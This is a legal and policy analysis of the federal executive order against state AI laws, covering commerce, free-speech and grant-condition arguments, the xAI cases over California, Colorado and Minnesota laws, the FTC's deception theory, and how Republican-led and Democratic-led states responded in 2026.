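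The producers said California's law would raise their costs by 9.2%, or more than $13 per pig. Four justices did not consider this a substantial burden, since farmers could comply, keep a separate supply for California, or stop selling there. The other five thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden, so Arnold & Porter is wrong to present the four justices' reasoning as the Court's. California still won because one of the five, Justice Amy Coney Barrett, believed that judges could not weigh money against a moral objection to cruelty.

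A company challenging an AI safety law could build on those five votes. A judge can compare compliance costs with deaths from a biological weapon more easily than with a moral objection, so Barrett's reason for siding with California might not apply. But the judge would need to know how much the law reduces the chance of such deaths, and nobody has a reliable estimate. Bullock expects judges to leave that question to legislators and thinks the best-known state AI laws would probably survive. He also notes that the Court in *Pike* distinguished Arizona's packing rule from safety legislation, a field in which it had long accepted local rules.

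The administration's best argument is that AI developers have fewer ways to avoid a state's law than pig farmers do. Perault and Ramaswamy cite the version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025, which covered any large enough model deployed in the state. Under that version, a developer in Texas could be liable because another company used its model in New York. A developer that had released its model for anyone to download could not realistically keep the model out of the state. Arnold & Porter agrees that challengers will do best against laws that a company cannot avoid by leaving the state's market or making a separate product for it.

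States can reply that this describes relatively few AI products. In 1997 a federal judge struck down a New York law on sexual material online, partly because website owners could not tell where their readers were. In 2025, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites check users' ages, and noted how much the internet had changed. Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* uses these cases to argue that companies can now adapt their services to each state.

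*Paxton* was a free speech case, so it supports that argument only indirectly. The argument is convincing for a chatbot that runs on its developer's own computers, because the developer can switch off a feature in one state. It is much weaker for downloadable models and for any law that requires a developer to train its model differently.

Perault and Ramaswamy also stress the cost to small firms, citing a study that found Europe's privacy law cut small companies' profits by 12%, compared with less than 5% for large ones. That cost is a weak basis for a commerce claim. Courts applying the *Pike* test consider whether a law burdens interstate trade too heavily, and a cost that falls equally on small firms in California and Texas does not by itself show that.

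The Justice Department first went to court in April 2026, when it joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law. It based its claim on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, not on interstate commerce.

### Compelled disclosure

The First Amendment limits state laws whether or not a president objects to them. When a state requires a company to publish information, it compels speech, and the outcome of a legal challenge often depends on which test the judge applies. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) distinguish three such tests in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*.

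| Test | Where it applies | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that dictate what a speaker must say | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law |
| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech, such as advertising | A substantial interest that the law directly advances, without going further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial | A reasonable relation to a substantial interest, without an undue burden |

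States usually win under *Zauderer* but rarely under strict scrutiny. Judges had long applied *Zauderer* to most factual disclosures by businesses, but its scope became less certain in 2018, when the Supreme Court refused to apply it to notices that California required from centres that counsel pregnant women against abortion. The Court considered abortion too controversial a subject.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, has since applied strict scrutiny to two California laws on internet companies and blocked both. One required social media companies to report how they handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The other required online services to assess the risks their products posed to children. In both cases the judges objected that the state was making companies give opinions on contested subjects. They suggested that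 California could still require a social media company to publish its existing moderation policy.

On 4 March 2026, in the first important ruling on an AI disclosure law, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to block California's AB 2013. The law requires generative AI developers to publish a summary of their training data, covering twelve topics such as where the data came from and whether they include personal information. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints much of the decision.

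Bernal found that AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech, because the summaries help people choose between AI models. He rejected xAI's argument that California was trying to influence the views the company's models express, since nothing in the law's text suggested that. But California's victory was provisional. Bernal applied the *Central Hudson* test, which is harder for the state to meet than *Zauderer*, and wrote that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning once both sides had produced more evidence.

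xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported. California answered in July that the summaries are "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026).

Two other cases from 2026 concern deepfakes. In one, a federal judge in September limited enforcement of a Montana law that required labels on AI fakes in campaign material (Ambarian, 2026, *Judge restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads*). That ruling is a poor guide to how courts will treat laws on AI developers, because political speech has the strongest First Amendment protection.

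xAI also sued over Minnesota's ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the trial judge refused to block the law in September 2026, mainly because the company had waited nearly three months to sue, and did not discuss whether its speech claim was likely to succeed. A federal appeals court later put the ban on hold, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*.

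The AI Litigation Task Force might find it harder to make speech claims than the private companies that brought the xAI cases, because the right to free speech belongs to the developer. In 1980 a federal appeals court refused to let the Justice Department sue Philadelphia over police violations of residents' rights, because no statute authorised the suit.

The speech argument is also awkward for an administration that wants a federal disclosure standard, because the First Amendment limits the federal government as well as the states. If a state cannot make a developer publish its opinion of its model's risks, a federal agency probably cannot either.

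### Conditions on federal grants

Congress can use grants to influence state laws that it could not change directly. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5% of certain highway funds from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. The Court said that a condition on a grant must serve the general welfare, be clear enough for states to know what they are accepting, and relate to the grant's purpose. It must not require states to violate the Constitution or put so much financial pressure on them that it amounts to compulsion.

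In 2012, the Court found that the federal government had put too much pressure on states to expand Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes. States that refused risked losing existing funds worth more than 10% of their overall budgets. An average state or territory's share of the BEAD non-deployment funds is only about 2% of the federal grants that it and its local governments receive in a single year. Some rural states would lose proportionally more, but compulsion is probably not the states' best argument.

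The states have a better argument in the wording of the BEAD statute. Congress gave them the money by formula, and Bullock points out that it does not appear to have let the Commerce Department withhold it for reasons unrelated to broadband. The states can also argue that Trump changed the terms afterwards, since they learned their allocations in June 2023, two and a half years before he announced the AI condition. Tech Policy Press' *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI* adds that Ted Cruz would hardly have needed legislation to create the condition if Commerce could already impose it. His use of legislation is suggestive but not conclusive, because Congress sometimes passes laws to settle doubts about existing powers.

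The administration has to connect AI laws to the purpose of BEAD. In the order, Trump told Commerce to explain how differing state AI laws could undermine broadband construction and the growth of AI services that need fast connections. This link is weak, because requiring an AI developer to publish a safety plan does not make it more expensive to lay cable in rural Montana.

A case about transport grants favours the states. The Transportation Department had made its grants conditional on states helping to enforce immigration law. In November 2025 a federal judge in Rhode Island ruled that the department had exceeded its powers under the grant statutes, acted arbitrarily, and violated constitutional limits on spending conditions.

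But states would find it harder to bring the same case over BEAD. Bullock explains that Congress exempted BEAD decisions from the usual federal law against arbitrary agency action. In lawsuits under the BEAD statute, judges can overturn a decision essentially only for corruption, fraud or misconduct. States would have to argue that these limits don't apply because Commerce acted outside the statute altogether. Courts sometimes accept that argument, but the exception is narrow. A state with a good case could still lose, or wait years for its money.

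Whether the government could lawfully withhold other discretionary grants for this purpose depends on the program. It would have a reasonable case if Congress gave an agency broad discretion over a grant to promote AI, but a poor one if the grant paid for bridges. Bullock thinks withholding most discretionary grants for this purpose would be unlawful.

### Does the FCC have power over AI?

A federal agency can displace state law only within the powers Congress has given it. The leading case is *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), in which the Supreme Court stopped the FCC from overriding state rules on how telephone companies accounted for the cost of their equipment. In 2019 a federal appeals court applied the same principle to internet service. The FCC had repealed its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally, and tried to stop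 states from adopting their own. The court held that the FCC could not ban state rules in an area it had no power to regulate.

The government's best argument comes from the Communications Act, which lets the FCC override state laws that effectively prevent companies from offering telecommunications services. If a state banned the AI software that a telephone company uses to run its network, the FCC might have grounds to override the ban. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, said in 2025 that the commission was "taking a look" at its powers over state AI laws.

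That argument would not work against most of the laws the order was meant to defeat, because a language model is not a telecommunications service, even if people use it over the internet. In January 2025 another federal appeals court struck down a new set of net neutrality rules, ruling that internet access itself was not a telecommunications service under the Act. If internet access is not one, it is difficult to see how a chatbot could be.

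Courts have also become less willing to let agencies find new powers in old statutes. In 2024 the Supreme Court stopped deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws, and it now expects clear permission from Congress when an agency claims power over a major national question. Bullock quotes Lawrence Spiwak, who strongly supports preemption but calls trying to achieve it through the Communications Act "a Quixotic exercise in futility."

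No court had a chance to decide the question in the order's first six months. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), the FCC could not start its proceeding on the order's schedule because the Commerce Department was late with its list of state laws. Bullock also found no case in which the Federal Trade Commission had used its authority over deceptive practices to preempt state civil rights or consumer laws.

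### Would California's SB 53 survive?

SB 53, California's AI safety law, would probably survive a commerce challenge. A free speech challenge would be much closer.

A claim that SB 53 favours California companies would be weak, because the state is mostly regulating its own industry. Mintz's *Charting the Future of AI Governance* (2025) notes that 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies are in California. The strength of a claim that SB 53 regulates conduct outside the state would depend on the company. California can point to residents who use a Seattle developer's model and could be hurt in an accident. It would have a much weaker case against a developer that didn't work in the state or offer its model there.

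To show an excessive burden, the challenger would need evidence of cost. Bullock says that SB 53 requires the kind of safety protocols every frontier developer already creates and publishes, so the additional cost may be small. A developer that spends $500 million a year would have to spend another $46 million on compliance to match the 9.2% increase that the pork producers alleged. A company could strengthen its case by showing that it had to change how it trained a model, or that California's requirements contradicted another state's. Either would be hard to prove because SB 53 mainly requires documents and reports.

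Each of SB 53's duties needs separate analysis in a free-speech challenge. The law's whistleblower protections, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists among its main provisions, do not make a company publish anything. Incident reports are fairly safe from such a challenge because they mostly record facts, such as what a model did and when. A developer's description of its existing safety procedures resembles the moderation policies that the Ninth Circuit suggested a state could make companies publish.

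The most vulnerable part is the duty to publish assessments of catastrophic risk. A developer must judge how likely its model is to help someone build a weapon, and the Ninth Circuit has already blocked a law that made companies give opinions about risks to children. Bernal's reasoning about training data would help California less here, because a customer may choose a model for the data behind it, but the victims of a catastrophe may never have used the model. California would have to persuade judges that risk assessments relate closely enough to the sale of a product to count as commercial speech.

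The state could not count on the *Zauderer* test either. The Ninth Circuit has refused to treat some cancer warnings as "uncontroversial" because scientists disagreed about the risk, and experts also disagree about catastrophic risk from AI. California can answer that SB 53 does not make any developer describe its model as dangerous. A company that thinks the risk is negligible can publish that conclusion and its reasons.

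A dispute over climate disclosure may show how judges will treat such assessments. California's SB 261 requires large companies to report their financial risks from climate change, and SB 253 requires them to report their emissions. In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit temporarily blocked SB 261 but left SB 253 in force, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261 Implementation Halted* (2025). At a hearing in January 2026 the judges tried to separate standardised facts from narratives that depend on a company's judgement, according to FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit’s SB 261 Oral Argument*.

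If judges draw that line for AI, the result will depend on how California enforces SB 53. The state would have a good defence if it accepted whatever risk assessment a developer already used. Its defence would be weaker if officials rejected an assessment because they thought it understated the danger.

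## What did federal agencies do to carry out the order?

Federal agencies carried out little of the December 2025 order on time. The Justice Department set up the AI Litigation Task Force a day early, and during 2026 the department took part in two lawsuits against state AI laws, both started by Elon Musk's company xAI. The Commerce Department probably never published its list of "onerous" state laws, on which much of the order depended. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed its policy statement sixteen weeks late, after Colorado had repealed the law the FTC used as its main example.

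| Duty | Deadline | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Set up the AI Litigation Task Force | 10 January 2026 | Done on 9 January |
| Publish an evaluation of state AI laws (Commerce) | 11 March 2026 | Probably unpublished |
| Issue a notice on remaining BEAD money (Commerce) | 11 March 2026 | Partial guidance on 3 September; states still waiting for the rest on 30 September |
| Review other discretionary grants (all agencies) | None | No sign by mid-June that the government had withheld money |
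| Open a proceeding on a disclosure standard (FCC) | 90 days after Commerce's list | Held up by the missing list |
| Issue a policy statement on deception and AI (FTC) | 11 March 2026 | Proposed on 1 July; apparently not final |
| Recommend a bill to Congress (Sacks and Kratsios) | None | The White House published a policy framework for Congress |

### The task force

Attorney General Pam Bondi created the task force with a one-page memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), sent to all Justice Department staff. She or someone she chooses leads it, and its members come from the department's senior offices, the Solicitor General's office and the Civil Division, which handles most of the government's civil lawsuits. Bondi copied the grounds for suing from Trump's order.

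By mid-June the White House had not indicated that it had gone to court against a state's AI law or withheld money from a state, according to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. On court action, this was accurate only in that the government had not filed a lawsuit of its own. The Justice Department had asked to join xAI's case against Colorado seven weeks earlier.

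Joining a company's lawsuit helps the government because the company can show that the law would harm it and can make free speech claims that belong to the company, not the United States. But the government then depends on the company's choice of which law to challenge and when, and in Minnesota the case nearly failed because of xAI's timing.

In November 2026 the Justice Department created another AI group. *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (Bonk, 2026) describes it as a unit to stop "bad actors at home or abroad" from manipulating AI. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) reports that it will coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI. This differs from the other group's job of suing states, and it is unclear how the two will divide their work.

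### The equal protection argument against Colorado

xAI sued Colorado on 9 April 2026 over SB 24-205, the state's algorithmic discrimination law. Legislators had postponed the law to 30 June, so no company yet had to comply with it. On 24 April the Justice Department asked to intervene, which means joining a lawsuit as a party with claims of one's own.

The department made two claims about Colorado's law, relying on the Fourteenth Amendment, which bars states from denying anyone "the equal protection of the laws." When a state treats people differently by race, judges apply strict scrutiny, a test the state usually fails. In 2023 the Supreme Court used this principle to end race-conscious university admissions.

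It objected first to the duty to prevent unintentional discrimination. Suppose a bank's software approves 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants, although nobody designed it to favour either group. A developer that wants to narrow the difference may adjust the software with race in mind. According to the argument, a state whose law pushes the developer to do so has caused unequal treatment by race. Justice Antonin Scalia raised a similar concern about federal employment law in 2009.

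The Supreme Court has never accepted that argument. It has allowed claims over unintentional discrimination in employment since 1971, and in 2015 it allowed them in housing, though it warned against racial quotas. A developer can reduce a disparity without classifying anyone, for instance by dropping a factor that does not help predict who will repay a loan. Colorado required reasonable care, not equal results. The department could have won on this claim only if judges had gone well beyond existing precedent, although the present Court might be willing to do so.

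The department also challenged an exemption in SB 24-205. The law did not treat a company's use of AI as discrimination if its sole purpose was to widen the pool of applicants or customers in order to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. This was the stronger claim, because Colorado itself had decided that some uses of race were acceptable and others were not. But a judge who objected only to the exemption could have struck it out and kept the rest, leaving companies with a stricter law than before.

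Department officials described the case in more political terms. Harmeet Dhillon, who heads the Civil Rights Division, said that Colorado was making companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology". Brett Shumate of the Civil Division repeated Trump's complaint that the law would force AI models to produce false results. Even if it did, the department would still have to show that the state was treating people differently by race or sex, because a false result does not by itself violate equal protection.

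Bondi's memo listed interstate commerce first among its grounds, but the department did not mention it when announcing the intervention. The Supreme Court's 2023 ruling on California's pork law had made commerce claims harder to win. The omission may also have a procedural reason. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the attorney general join a private equal protection lawsuit if the case concerns race, colour, religion, sex or national origin and is of general public importance, which gave the department a clear route into xAI's case.

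### What Colorado's new law did to the case

In May, within weeks of the intervention, Colorado's legislature passed a narrower replacement for the original law by large majorities in both chambers. By 13 July, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) described the original law as repealed.

Federal judges generally dismiss a request to block a law that no longer exists. In 2020, for example, the Supreme Court dropped most of a challenge to New York City's limits on transporting guns because the city had changed the rule. But in 1993 the Court let contractors continue an equal protection case against Jacksonville, Florida, after the city replaced a program that reserved contracts for minority-owned firms with a similar one. xAI and the Justice Department could rely on the Jacksonville case only if Colorado's new law kept the features they objected to.

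The replacement therefore removed most of what the two plaintiffs were challenging. No judge appears to have ruled on the equal protection claim before legislators acted, so other states that want to regulate unintentional discrimination by AI still don't know whether the claim would succeed against them.

### Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools

The second case concerned sexual deepfakes, on which the parties mostly agree. Minnesota's HF 1606 passed the state Senate unanimously and the House with one vote against, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Governor Tim Walz, a Democrat, signed it in May 2026. The law bars operators of websites, apps and other software from letting users turn a photo of an identifiable person into a realistic image of intimate body parts not shown in the photo. Penalties run up to $500,000, and victims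 can sue.

xAI, which makes the image generator Grok Imagine, sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. It argued that the ban restricts free speech and would punish a company whenever a user managed to create a forbidden image, whatever the company knew or intended. The company says that it already prohibits such images, and it has sued users who it says got around its safeguards.

On 18 August the Justice Department filed a statement of interest in the case over Minnesota's "nudify" ban. Such a statement gives the government's opinion on a case without making it a party. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the department took no side on whether the judge should block the ban. The department argued that the ban goes further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry.

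Neither point is a strong legal objection. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act requires websites to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a complaint, while Minnesota requires companies to prevent some of those images from being made. A company can comply with both, so the stricter state law stands unless Congress meant its Act to bar stricter state laws. The warning about the industry is a policy argument that a legislature could consider, but it does not make a law unconstitutional.

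The filing was also politically awkward. The White House had said it would not target state laws that protect children and consumers, and David Sacks had promised at the order's signing to protect "kid safety". Minnesota says it passed the ban partly to combat a "staggering amount" of child sexual abuse material made with products like Grok Imagine, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The department did not ask the judge to strike down the law, so it arguably kept the promise. But it had criticised a popular law against sexual deepfakes in a technology company's lawsuit, and Republican governors might reasonably take that as a warning that the promise has limits.

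Judge Donovan Frank had already refused xAI an emergency order on 31 July. The docket at AI Challenge Watch records his reasoning that a company facing immediate harm would not have waited until three days before the law took effect to ask for help. On 4 September he also refused a longer-lasting injunction, finding that the harm to the public weighed "heavily in favor of the state", as quoted in Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*.

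On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six nearby states, put the ban on hold while xAI appeals. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons. Judges deciding such requests normally consider whether the company is likely to win, the potential harm to each side, and the public interest. The order therefore suggests that at least some of the judges take xAI's speech claim seriously, but it does not show whether the Justice Department's statement influenced them.

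### Did Commerce ever publish its list?

The evidence is mixed but suggests that the Department of Commerce did not publish the evaluation. Law firms reported in the spring that it had missed its 11 March deadline, and the Washington Legal Foundation blamed the delay for holding up the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). One wiki, however, states that Commerce published the evaluation.

The wiki is probably wrong, because publication would have had visible effects. It would have started the FCC's 90-day clock and shown states whether they risked losing broadband money. The Associated Press's June review of the order's results mentioned the list only as something Trump had told Commerce to draw up. In July, the FTC's example of a harmful state law was Colorado's, which Trump had already named. Commerce almost certainly missed the deadline. It may have finished the evaluation later without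 attracting much notice, but other agencies' actions don't suggest that they had it.

The delay may have a political explanation, though this is speculation. An honest list of laws that burden AI companies would probably include some from Republican states, such as Utah's disclosure rules or the growing number of laws on companion chatbots. Naming those laws would anger governors whom the White House needs, but if Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, named only laws from Democratic states, those states could more easily argue that the list was partisan. He could avoid both problems by publishing nothing.

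The FCC did not have to do anything without the list of conflicting state laws that Trump wanted it to work from. Its chairman could open a proceeding early, but he would have to do so without the list, and the FCC's legal power over AI is doubtful.

### The broadband money

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that runs BEAD, also missed its 11 March deadline for guidance on the non-deployment funds. The order would deny these funds to states with onerous AI laws. On 30 June the NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, told a House subcommittee that guidance on about $20 billion would come "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026).

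Part of the decision on leftover BEAD broadband money came on 3 September. *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (Neenan, 2026) reports that states would use some of the money for another round of network construction. It would reach homes and businesses that still lacked service but had not been eligible in the previous year's bidding. Dan Sullivan, a Republican senator from Alaska, praised the decision because it would expand broadband in his state, according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026).

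NTIA left other uses of the money for a later update. The next day it said the update was not coming right away (Neenan, 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*). About $21 billion remained in the program.

On 30 September six senators wrote to Lutnick and Roth asking them to release the guidance. They wanted to know how states could spend the money on activities beyond construction. Jeanne Shaheen, a New Hampshire Democrat, and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, led the letter, according to *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026). Another Republican, two Democrats and an independent also signed. The letter is good evidence that the delay annoyed both parties, but no evidence that the two Republicans objected to a condition on AI laws.

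The delay also weakened the threat to withhold money. While every state was waiting, neither Colorado nor Wyoming could get the money sooner by repealing a law. The new construction round will leave less money for Commerce to withhold. A governor who did not know the final terms might still have been cautious about signing an AI bill, so the threat could have had some effect without being carried out.

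A dispute in California suggests how states may respond if Commerce imposes conditions. In November 2026 the state's utilities commission accepted $1.4 billion in BEAD money, even though advocacy groups feared that the grant terms would override state regulations. It also wrote to Commerce that the terms were vague and did not override state law. *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the administration gave little weight to the objection. The money was apparently for construction, and the order does not threaten construction funds, so the dispute did not test the AI condition. But it shows that a state can accept a grant before settling a dispute over its terms.

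### The FTC's theory of deception

On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on "Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems". The FTC applied the federal ban on deceptive business practices to AI in four steps:

1. Companies market their AI systems as useful and reliable, so customers expect accurate and objective answers.
2. A company that secretly steers its system's answers towards an ideological aim disappoints that expectation and may therefore be deceiving its customers.
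3. Some state laws, such as Colorado's, appear to make companies steer answers in this way.
4. Such a law conflicts with the federal ban on deception, so federal law preempts it to the extent of the conflict.

The first two steps have some merit. If a developer advertised a chatbot as politically neutral while training it to favour one party, the FTC could bring an ordinary deception case. But the commission would infer a promise of neutrality from much more general advertising. Keith Fentonmiller, in Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026), objects that the proposal does not identify any false advertisement or deceived consumer. Every developer also steers its models to some extent, for example to make them polite or to stop them from explaining how to build a bomb, so the FTC would have to decide which of these choices are ideological.

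The argument for preemption is weaker still, because the FTC calls steering deceptive when its aims are "undisclosed", and a company can disclose them to its customers. An employer that buys hiring software, for example, is not deceived if the developer explains that it adjusted the software to comply with Colorado law. The developer has then obeyed both federal and Colorado law. The two would conflict only if the state required companies to alter answers and also forbade them to say so, which Colorado's law did not do.

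A policy statement also lacks the force of law. It announces how an agency intends to use its powers, and judges need not accept its view of preemption. In 2009 the Supreme Court gave no weight to the Food and Drug Administration's view, published in the introduction to a regulation, that federal labelling rules preempted state lawsuits.

The proposal puts more pressure on companies than on states. The FTC warned that companies that "alter or steer" outputs to comply with state laws risk federal enforcement, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. A developer could face a state penalty for ignoring the state law or a federal investigation for complying with it. Large developers can afford lawyers to work out how to handle the conflict, but a small company might stop selling in the state.

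Critics also objected to the proposal on free speech grounds. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argue in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself the "arbiter of truth." The Techdirt article cites a 2011 Supreme Court decision that gave video games full First Amendment protection and a 2024 decision about how social media companies arrange what users see. In the 2024 case, the Court said a state could not interfere with private speech to achieve its own idea of ideological balance.

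The FTC can answer that the Constitution does not protect false advertising. That gives it a strong case for punishing companies that lie about how they train their models, but a much weaker one for judging whether a chatbot's answers are biased. The administration had accused Colorado of dictating what AI models produce, so it would have difficulty defending a federal agency that began to do the same.

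The FTC's commissioners approved the proposal 2 to 0. Trump had removed both Democratic commissioners in March 2025, so the vote doesn't show support from both parties. Comments closed on 31 July, and the FTC appears not to have adopted a final version since. The proposal's main example was a Colorado law that the state had replaced before the FTC published the proposal.

### Which laws changed, and was the order the reason?

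In the year after Trump signed the order, federal courts blocked or limited at least two state AI laws. The Eighth Circuit suspended Minnesota's ban on nudify tools, and a judge restricted Montana's law on deepfakes in campaign advertisements. Both rulings were based on free speech claims, and neither relied on the order. xAI could have brought the Minnesota case without it.

Colorado's discrimination law is the state law most likely to have changed because of federal pressure. The timing suggests a connection, since Trump named the law in December, the Justice Department challenged it in April, and legislators replaced it in May. Defending a lawsuit against the federal government is expensive, and some legislators may have wanted to avoid it.

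But Colorado's law already faced opposition. Governor Polis complained about it the day he signed it in 2024, businesses lobbied against its costs, and in 2025, months before the order, legislators postponed its start to 30 June 2026. They then had to act in the spring session if they wanted to change the law before it took effect. Most Democrats and most Republicans voted for the replacement, which is consistent with two years of growing dissatisfaction. The federal case probably helped those who wanted a narrower law, but Colorado would very likely have changed it anyway.

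New York's RAISE Act is a weaker example of a state yielding to the order. Governor Hochul signed a weakened version eight days after the order, but she took the new text largely from California's SB 53, which the White House had attacked in its draft order, so she was probably not trying to placate Trump. Lobbying by technology companies and Hochul's own wish to match California's rules better explain the changes.

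According to the ABC News story, states had already retreated from broad AI bills, including some on bias, before Trump intervened, because governors vetoed or derailed measures they considered too hard on the industry. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 more than a year before the order.

The Justice Department's two known court filings concerned discrimination and sexual images. The department does not appear to have sued over California's or New York's AI safety laws, even though Trump's instructions on compelled disclosure gave it an obvious reason to examine them.

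## How did Republican-led and Democratic-led states respond to the order?

Republican-led and Democratic-led states both kept passing AI laws in 2026, but only Democratic-led states passed laws on catastrophic risk. Republicans in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee proposed safety rules for developers of frontier AI models, then postponed or dropped them after White House officials objected. In Democratic-led Illinois, most Republican legislators voted for similar rules.

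Despite the order, state legislators, including Republicans, introduced more AI bills than in 2025, according to *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* (Levy, 2026). Direct lobbying had more effect than the order. White House officials urged legislators or governors in at least six Republican-controlled states to weaken or abandon AI bills, according to *White House Pressures GOP-led States to Back Off AI Regulations* (PYMNTS, 2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation.

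### Utah's AI safety bill

Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who had criticised the 2025 moratorium, sponsored HB 286, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026). The bill would have required developers of frontier models to publish plans for public safety and child protection, along with summaries of their risk assessments. It would also have protected whistleblowers. JD Supra reported that a Utah House committee approved the bill unanimously.

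On 12 February 2026 the White House office that deals with state governments sent Utah a memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026). The one-sentence memo calls HB 286 "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda" and gives no legal reason. Days later the House majority leader, Republican Casey Snider, moved to postpone the bill, and it never received a final vote, according to UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026). The Republican speaker said he understood the administration's concerns, while Governor Spencer Cox, also a Republican, said regulation should be left to the states.

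The unanimous committee vote and the sudden halt make the memo a convincing explanation. But the memo did not mention HB 438, a bill on the safety of companion chatbots that Utah legislators also rejected. The bill passed the House 68 to 1 but fell three votes short in the Senate, according to KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm*. Levy lists Utah among the states that did pass a law in 2026 requiring developers to embed data showing whether AI had made or altered a photo or video.

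### Louisiana and the broadband money

In March, Louisiana legislators began to withdraw some of the nearly 20 AI bills they had introduced. Louisiana Illuminator's *Louisiana scraps some, but not all, AI proposals after Trump threats* (2026) reports that six legislators shelved seven bills. These would have, for example, limited AI in health insurance decisions or made employers disclose their use of it, and none was an AI safety bill.

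Several Louisiana legislators said the office of Governor Jeff Landry, a Republican, had asked them to stop pursuing AI bills. Vincent Cox, a Republican representative, withdrew two bills because "rural Louisiana needs that broadband money." Broadband Breakfast's *Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD Funding* (2026) reported that Jay Luneau, a Democratic senator, dropped his insurance bill for the same reason. So members of both parties dropped bills because of the threat to broadband funding, even though the Commerce Department had not yet released the money to any state.

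Besides broadband, the Senate president, Republican Cameron Henry, mentioned worries about unintended effects on industries that already use AI, such as health care. The Pelican Institute, a conservative think tank close to Landry, had publicly encouraged legislators to back off.

Three bills against AI-generated sexual images of children went ahead, and each passed one chamber unanimously. That fits the order's exception for child safety, but one of the shelved bills also concerned child safety. It would have limited how chatbots interact with children.

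### DeSantis and the Florida House

Ron DeSantis's "AI Bill of Rights", sponsored by Republican senator Tom Leek, would have required a parent's consent before a child could open an account with a companion chatbot, and would have let parents see their children's conversations. The Florida Senate passed it 35 to 2 on 4 March, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Florida AI Bill of Rights 2026* (2026). Both opponents were Republicans, according to News From The States, so every Democrat who voted supported a Republican governor's bill.

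The Republican speaker of the Florida House, Daniel Perez, refused to bring up the AI Bill of Rights, saying that AI policy belonged to Washington. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that White House officials had contacted Perez in February about opposing the bill. DeSantis called a special session in April. The Senate passed a refiled version 37 to 1 (Costeines, 2026, *Florida Senate Again Passes AI Bill of Rights, House Approval Dead*), but the House again declined to consider it.

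Florida is weaker evidence of White House influence than Utah. Perez had "long butted heads with the governor", according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida House Only Addressing Redistricting in Special Session* (2026), and in April he also ignored DeSantis's bill on vaccine mandates. Axios' *Florida House snubs DeSantis again, punting AI and vaccine bills* (2026) attributes both refusals to the governor's declining power near the end of his term. Perez may have agreed with the White House, but he had reason to block the AI bill anyway.

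### When safety bills became chatbot bills

Republican sponsors in Nebraska and Tennessee kept the parts of their bills on chatbots and gave up the parts on frontier developers. Tanya Storer's bill in Nebraska would have made AI companies write safety plans, disclose risks and report harm to the state attorney general. Ken Yager's bill in Tennessee combined rules for frontier developers with protections for children.

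On 7 April, Yager told a committee that the White House had phoned that morning and that "this bill was amended at the suggestion of the White House." He said the new version would regulate "only chatbots" and would not regulate a company simply for being a frontier developer. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Storer's bill was narrowed in the same way. A source familiar with the matter told Axios that the bills came up in broader conversations between administration and state officials about Trump's priorities.

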